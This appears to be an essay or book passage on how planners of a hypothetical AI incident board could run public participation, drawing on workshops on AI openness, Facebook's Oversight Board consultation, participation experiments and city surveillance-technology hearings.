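Developers could dominate the first workshop on the incident board as easily as the board's later reviews. Participants influence a roadmap partly by defining the problem. Developers may say that AI accidents keep happening because companies have no safe way to share lessons, which would probably lead planners to design a confidential reporting scheme. The parents of an injured child may answer that nobody will tell them what went wrong, which would probably lead planners to design public reports. Participants also bring knowledge. A nurse may know that colleagues have stopped reporting missed tumours because the form takes 40 minutes. Some participants also belong to groups that must later consent to the board, such as the finance ministry, the opposition party and the hospitals. Planners need both the people who can block the board and those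 who know most about the accidents, because they are often not the same people.

### Consultation or a share in the decision?

In a consultation, planners ask people for their views but remain free to ignore them. People share in the decision if the planners cannot go ahead without their agreement. A duty to answer every objection in public falls between the two.

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI governance and places many user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the middle, because they give people no enforceable influence. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that some critics call this "participation-washing". It also accepts that technical oversight or legal accountability may limit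 what participants can decide in fields such as healthcare. Patients could reasonably help to decide which injuries the incident board should treat as serious, but they should not vote on whether a software update caused a particular injury.

### Thirteen experts or a wider public?

A small group of experts can meet within weeks and use technical language without explaining it. Its members may also be more candid. A developer's lawyer might admit to a dozen people in private that the company deletes its logs, but probably not at a public hearing.

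Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describe a British workshop of this kind in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, on AI systems that form long relationships with their users. They deliberately kept it to 13 people: five university researchers, four regulators, and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. The participants rarely disagreed. Pi and colleagues suggest this was partly because the group discussed general challenges rather than predicting specific harms, and partly because most of its members worked on AI safety or critical theory about AI, not on building AI tools.

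A small group can also miss harms. Suppose one person in 20 knows about a certain kind of AI accident. A random group of 13 people would have a 49% chance of including someone who knows, and a group of 75 would have a 98% chance. But organisers rarely choose at random. If only patients' families know about the problem and the organisers invite only professionals, a bigger workshop will not uncover it.

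Countries with little AI industry have similar reasons to take part. Their hospitals and banks will use foreign systems, and a network of incident boards would need these countries' accident records. A government that had no part in writing the network's rules has less reason to share its records.

### The openness workshop

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger workshop about how far developers should let other people inspect, use and change their AI systems. A steering committee helped draw up a list of 88 people, and participants nominated 12 more. Of these 100 people, 75 registered. About 55% of them worked mainly in universities, 20% in civil society, 15% in industry and 9% in government. Most lived in the United States, and others came from Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico, Nigeria and Britain.

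After a day of talks, participants spent the second day in groups of seven to nine, which the organisers had mixed by sector and background. In the visioning session, they described the world they wanted in ten years and AI's part in it. In the action-planning session, they worked backwards from that vision to the actions needed to achieve it, under eight headings such as governance, infrastructure and funding. The third session produced a research roadmap of open questions and the knowledge and methods researchers still need. The published table of actions and research priorities gives no dates, costs or responsible organisations, so it is more of an agenda than a roadmap in the sense used here.

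The groups largely agreed that they wanted a future with shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and respect for the environment, but they disagreed about what actions to take. Some proposals made openness compulsory, while others allowed a system to stay closed to protect marginalised communities. One proposal would have shielded open developers from legal penalties, and another would have made developers liable for foreseeable harms. Participants also disagreed about whether to release more models or help more people use the existing ones, and whether openness would spread power by itself or only if a wider range of people built and governed the systems.

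Smith and colleagues say they designed the workshop not to seek consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minorities and hide conflicts of interest. Later, they write that they had initially designed it expecting participants' visions to converge. These statements may be compatible, since organisers can expect agreement without forcing it. But readers cannot tell how much of the approach the team planned and how much it adopted when participants did not agree. Publishing the facilitators' plan beforehand would have settled this.

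### What a vote adds and what it hides

The San Francisco hackathon gave each participant three votes, and the Millennium Project had its panel rate five institutions. Both methods produce a ranking that a planner can use quickly. But if the 75 people at the openness workshop had voted 45 to 30 for compulsory openness, a short report might have recommended it without mentioning that 40% of participants were opposed, or why.

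Smith and colleagues preserve both positions but do not report how many people held each one, so the exception for marginalised communities might have had one supporter or 30. The team identified most of the disagreements by comparing written proposals that could not easily coexist, rather than by listening for open arguments. The planners of the incident board could publish how many people supported each position along with the losing side's reasons, much as Motorola attached minority reports to its roadmaps.

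Reports of consensus need to be read with the same care. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 scholars and practitioners, according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024). Mozilla's *Policy Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* reports a consensus on the need to "explore and advocate for a multidimensional openness approach". People who want compulsory openness and people who want exceptions could both agree with that statement, so it would not help a legislator choose between the two positions.

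### Who called the meeting?

Mozilla and the US National Science Foundation also helped to fund the openness workshop, and one of the paper's 23 authors works at Mozilla. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) describes the organisation as a vocal advocate for openness in AI policy. These ties do not make the workshop's findings wrong, and the paper discloses the funding. But the organisers sought people with experience of open software or of AI's effects on equity, rights and sustainability. Their stated criteria do not mention security specialists, who might have asked whether developers should release the most capable models at all.

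Facebook had a much larger stake when it consulted the public on its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. According to Facebook (2019), more than 650 people from 88 countries attended workshops and other meetings, and 1,206 people answered an online questionnaire. Its report includes some harsh criticism, such as the view that the consultation was not transparent enough to give the process any legitimacy.

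However, Facebook had already decided a good deal. Klonick (2020), in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, recounts that in January 2018 the company hired the head of the team that would build the board, a year before it published a draft charter and began the main consultation. It had also excluded the ranking of posts in users' feeds and decisions about AI from the board's scope.

At the first workshop, in Singapore, about 40 guests expected staff to explain the board, but staff expected them to say what it should be, so staff reorganised the second day around group exercises. At later workshops, participants acted as board members and voted on two invented cases. Employees at the tables looked for possible members of the real board, noting who listened and who was willing to change their mind. Guests who hoped for a seat had some reason not to attack the whole idea of a board.

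Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) sets the comments beside the final charter, which makes it possible to check what changed.

| Question | Draft | What participants wanted | Final charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the first members? | Facebook | Many wanted an outside selection committee, an idea raised at all six workshops | Facebook picks the co-chairs, then chooses the rest with them |
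| Who can remove a member? | Facebook, if the member breaks the terms of appointment | Clearer grounds, and a role for the board | Trustees, but never because of a decision about content |
| How long can members serve? | Three years, renewable once | Opinions varied; some wanted staggered terms | Up to three staggered terms of three years |

Facebook also set up a trust to pay the members, as most people who commented on independence had suggested. These are real changes, but the company kept control of the first appointments. Facebook also credits feedback for the rule that both users and the company can submit cases, although that rule was already in the draft.

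The Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Five years later, the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* called it the only body of its kind. Because no similar body exists, nobody can compare the Board with one that a company founded without consulting anyone.

### What should a workshop report disclose?

Confidentiality can make conveners' influence harder to see. The Linux Foundation's *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI* describes a forum held under the Chatham House Rule and names none of the participants. The rule may have helped people speak freely, but readers cannot check whether the industry experts came from ten companies or one. Organisers could ask participants in advance for permission to publish their names, and keep secret only who said what.

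There seems to be no common standard for such reports. The table below lists a suggested minimum, with invented entries for a workshop on the incident board.

| Subject | What readers need to know | Entry for the incident board |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who paid, and what policy they favour | The ministry paid $40,000. A developer that opposes compelled testimony paid six people's travel. |
| Invitations | Who chose the guests, and who stayed away | The ministry invited 60 people and 38 came. Nine of the 12 injured people declined. |
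| Dissent | How many people objected to each recommendation, and why | Eleven opposed compelled testimony, mostly because they thought witnesses would say less. |
| From notes to text | Who wrote the recommendations, and what they left out | Two outsiders sorted 52 proposals and dropped seven, which an annex lists. Participants had two weeks to object. |

The entry on invitations would change how readers interpret the rest. If nine of the 12 injured people invited declined, perhaps because nobody offered to pay for a day off work, the views expressed at the workshop came mainly from professionals.

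Organisers have the most discretion when they turn notes into text. At the openness workshop, the researcher who led the analysis had also helped lead the facilitation, and discussed the interpretation with co-authors who had taken part. One member of Pi's team sorted the notes into themes, two others reviewed them, and the team checked the results against the original notes. Both papers disclose these procedures, but neither procedure gives the final judgement to someone outside the project.

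When a report prints participants' notes, readers can check its summary against them. *Co-futuring* (Ravetz, 2025) does this for a 90-minute workshop in Vienna on methods for thinking collectively about the future. One participant complained in a note on democracy that participation is "time-consuming and frustrating", while the session summary concludes that the organiser's type of method is "clearly the way to go here".

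### Does participation change the result?

The cleanest evidence comes from village roads and water supplies, not from regulators. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes an experiment in which 49 Indonesian villages were randomly assigned to choose their proposals for a development programme either at meetings, which officials and other local representatives dominated, or by direct vote. About 80% of villagers voted, roughly 20 times as many as usually came to the meetings.

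Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. Voting did not change the type of general project villages chose, such as a road or an irrigation system. But villagers who had voted were much more satisfied, thought the choice fairer and were more willing to contribute labour or materials. The vote moved the women's projects towards poorer areas, but also brought the type of project closer to what village elites preferred. Villages with and without a vote drew up their lists of options in the same way, and Olken suggests that elites had more influence over these lists in poorer areas.

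The experiment supports using participation to win acceptance, but it also shows how a government could misuse participation. If a ministry let the public choose among three nearly identical incident boards, people might like the result better without influencing anything important. They would have more influence if they helped write the list of options.

Research on constitutions supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) covers 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. Public participation was associated with more democracy afterwards, and participation in the drafting mattered much more than a referendum at the end. But rulers who let citizens help with a draft may already intend to share power, which could explain the association. Eisenstadt and colleagues tested for this kind of problem and concluded that the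 process itself mattered. Their two measures of democracy also give different results, with one showing gains after 73 constitutions and the other after only 51.

Other results are less favourable. Eisenstadt and colleagues cite a study of 195 constitutions that found no link between public consultation and better protection of political rights, and a study from Uganda in which taking part made citizens more sceptical of their government. *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer, 2021) used data from 1900 to 2015 and found that liberal democracy improved when political elites with different groups of supporters agreed on the constitution's text. The effect was probably larger in the short term, because leaders can later break the agreement.

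A constitution covers far more than an incident board, so these studies are only a rough guide. Still, they give the planners a reason to talk to the opposition party as well as patients. Patients can improve the draft, but the opposition may be in government when the power to compel testimony comes up for renewal.

Somebody would have to track each suggestion to learn whether participation changed the board's design. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith did this in Spain, tracing what became of 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities. The board's planners could start listing proposals at their first workshop and record whether they adopted, changed or rejected each one.

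### Meetings that lend approval

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about how American public bodies use AI and surveillance technology. They argue that officials tend to record what fits their forms, such as attendance and comments on data security, and lose the objections that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all. The record then makes it look as if the community approved the decision.

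Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county cited six meetings about the project as evidence of community engagement. The outside participants named in its evaluation were mostly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents shows the scored families taking part or discusses the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

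Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. When the contract came before the city council for renewal in 2020, opponents testified that the city was using racially biased technology on its Black residents, but the council renewed it. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology, but it let them define the emergencies that would exempt them.

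Oakland, California, gave participation more legal force. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs, but it can overrule the commission. Even this advisory role was hard to carry out. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

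Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different parts of their argument, so the cases cannot show how common the problem is. Documents also reveal little about private conversations in which an objection may have changed an official's mind. For Detroit, they took the testimony and the council's response from a news report, which may have left out some of the discussion.

The incident board's planners could still learn from Oakland. They might set up a panel of patients, workers and other affected people, and require the minister to answer each of its objections in writing, including any objection to having a board at all, before introducing the bill. Two full-time staff to obtain documents and check the answers would cost $300,000 a year at the drafters' rate.
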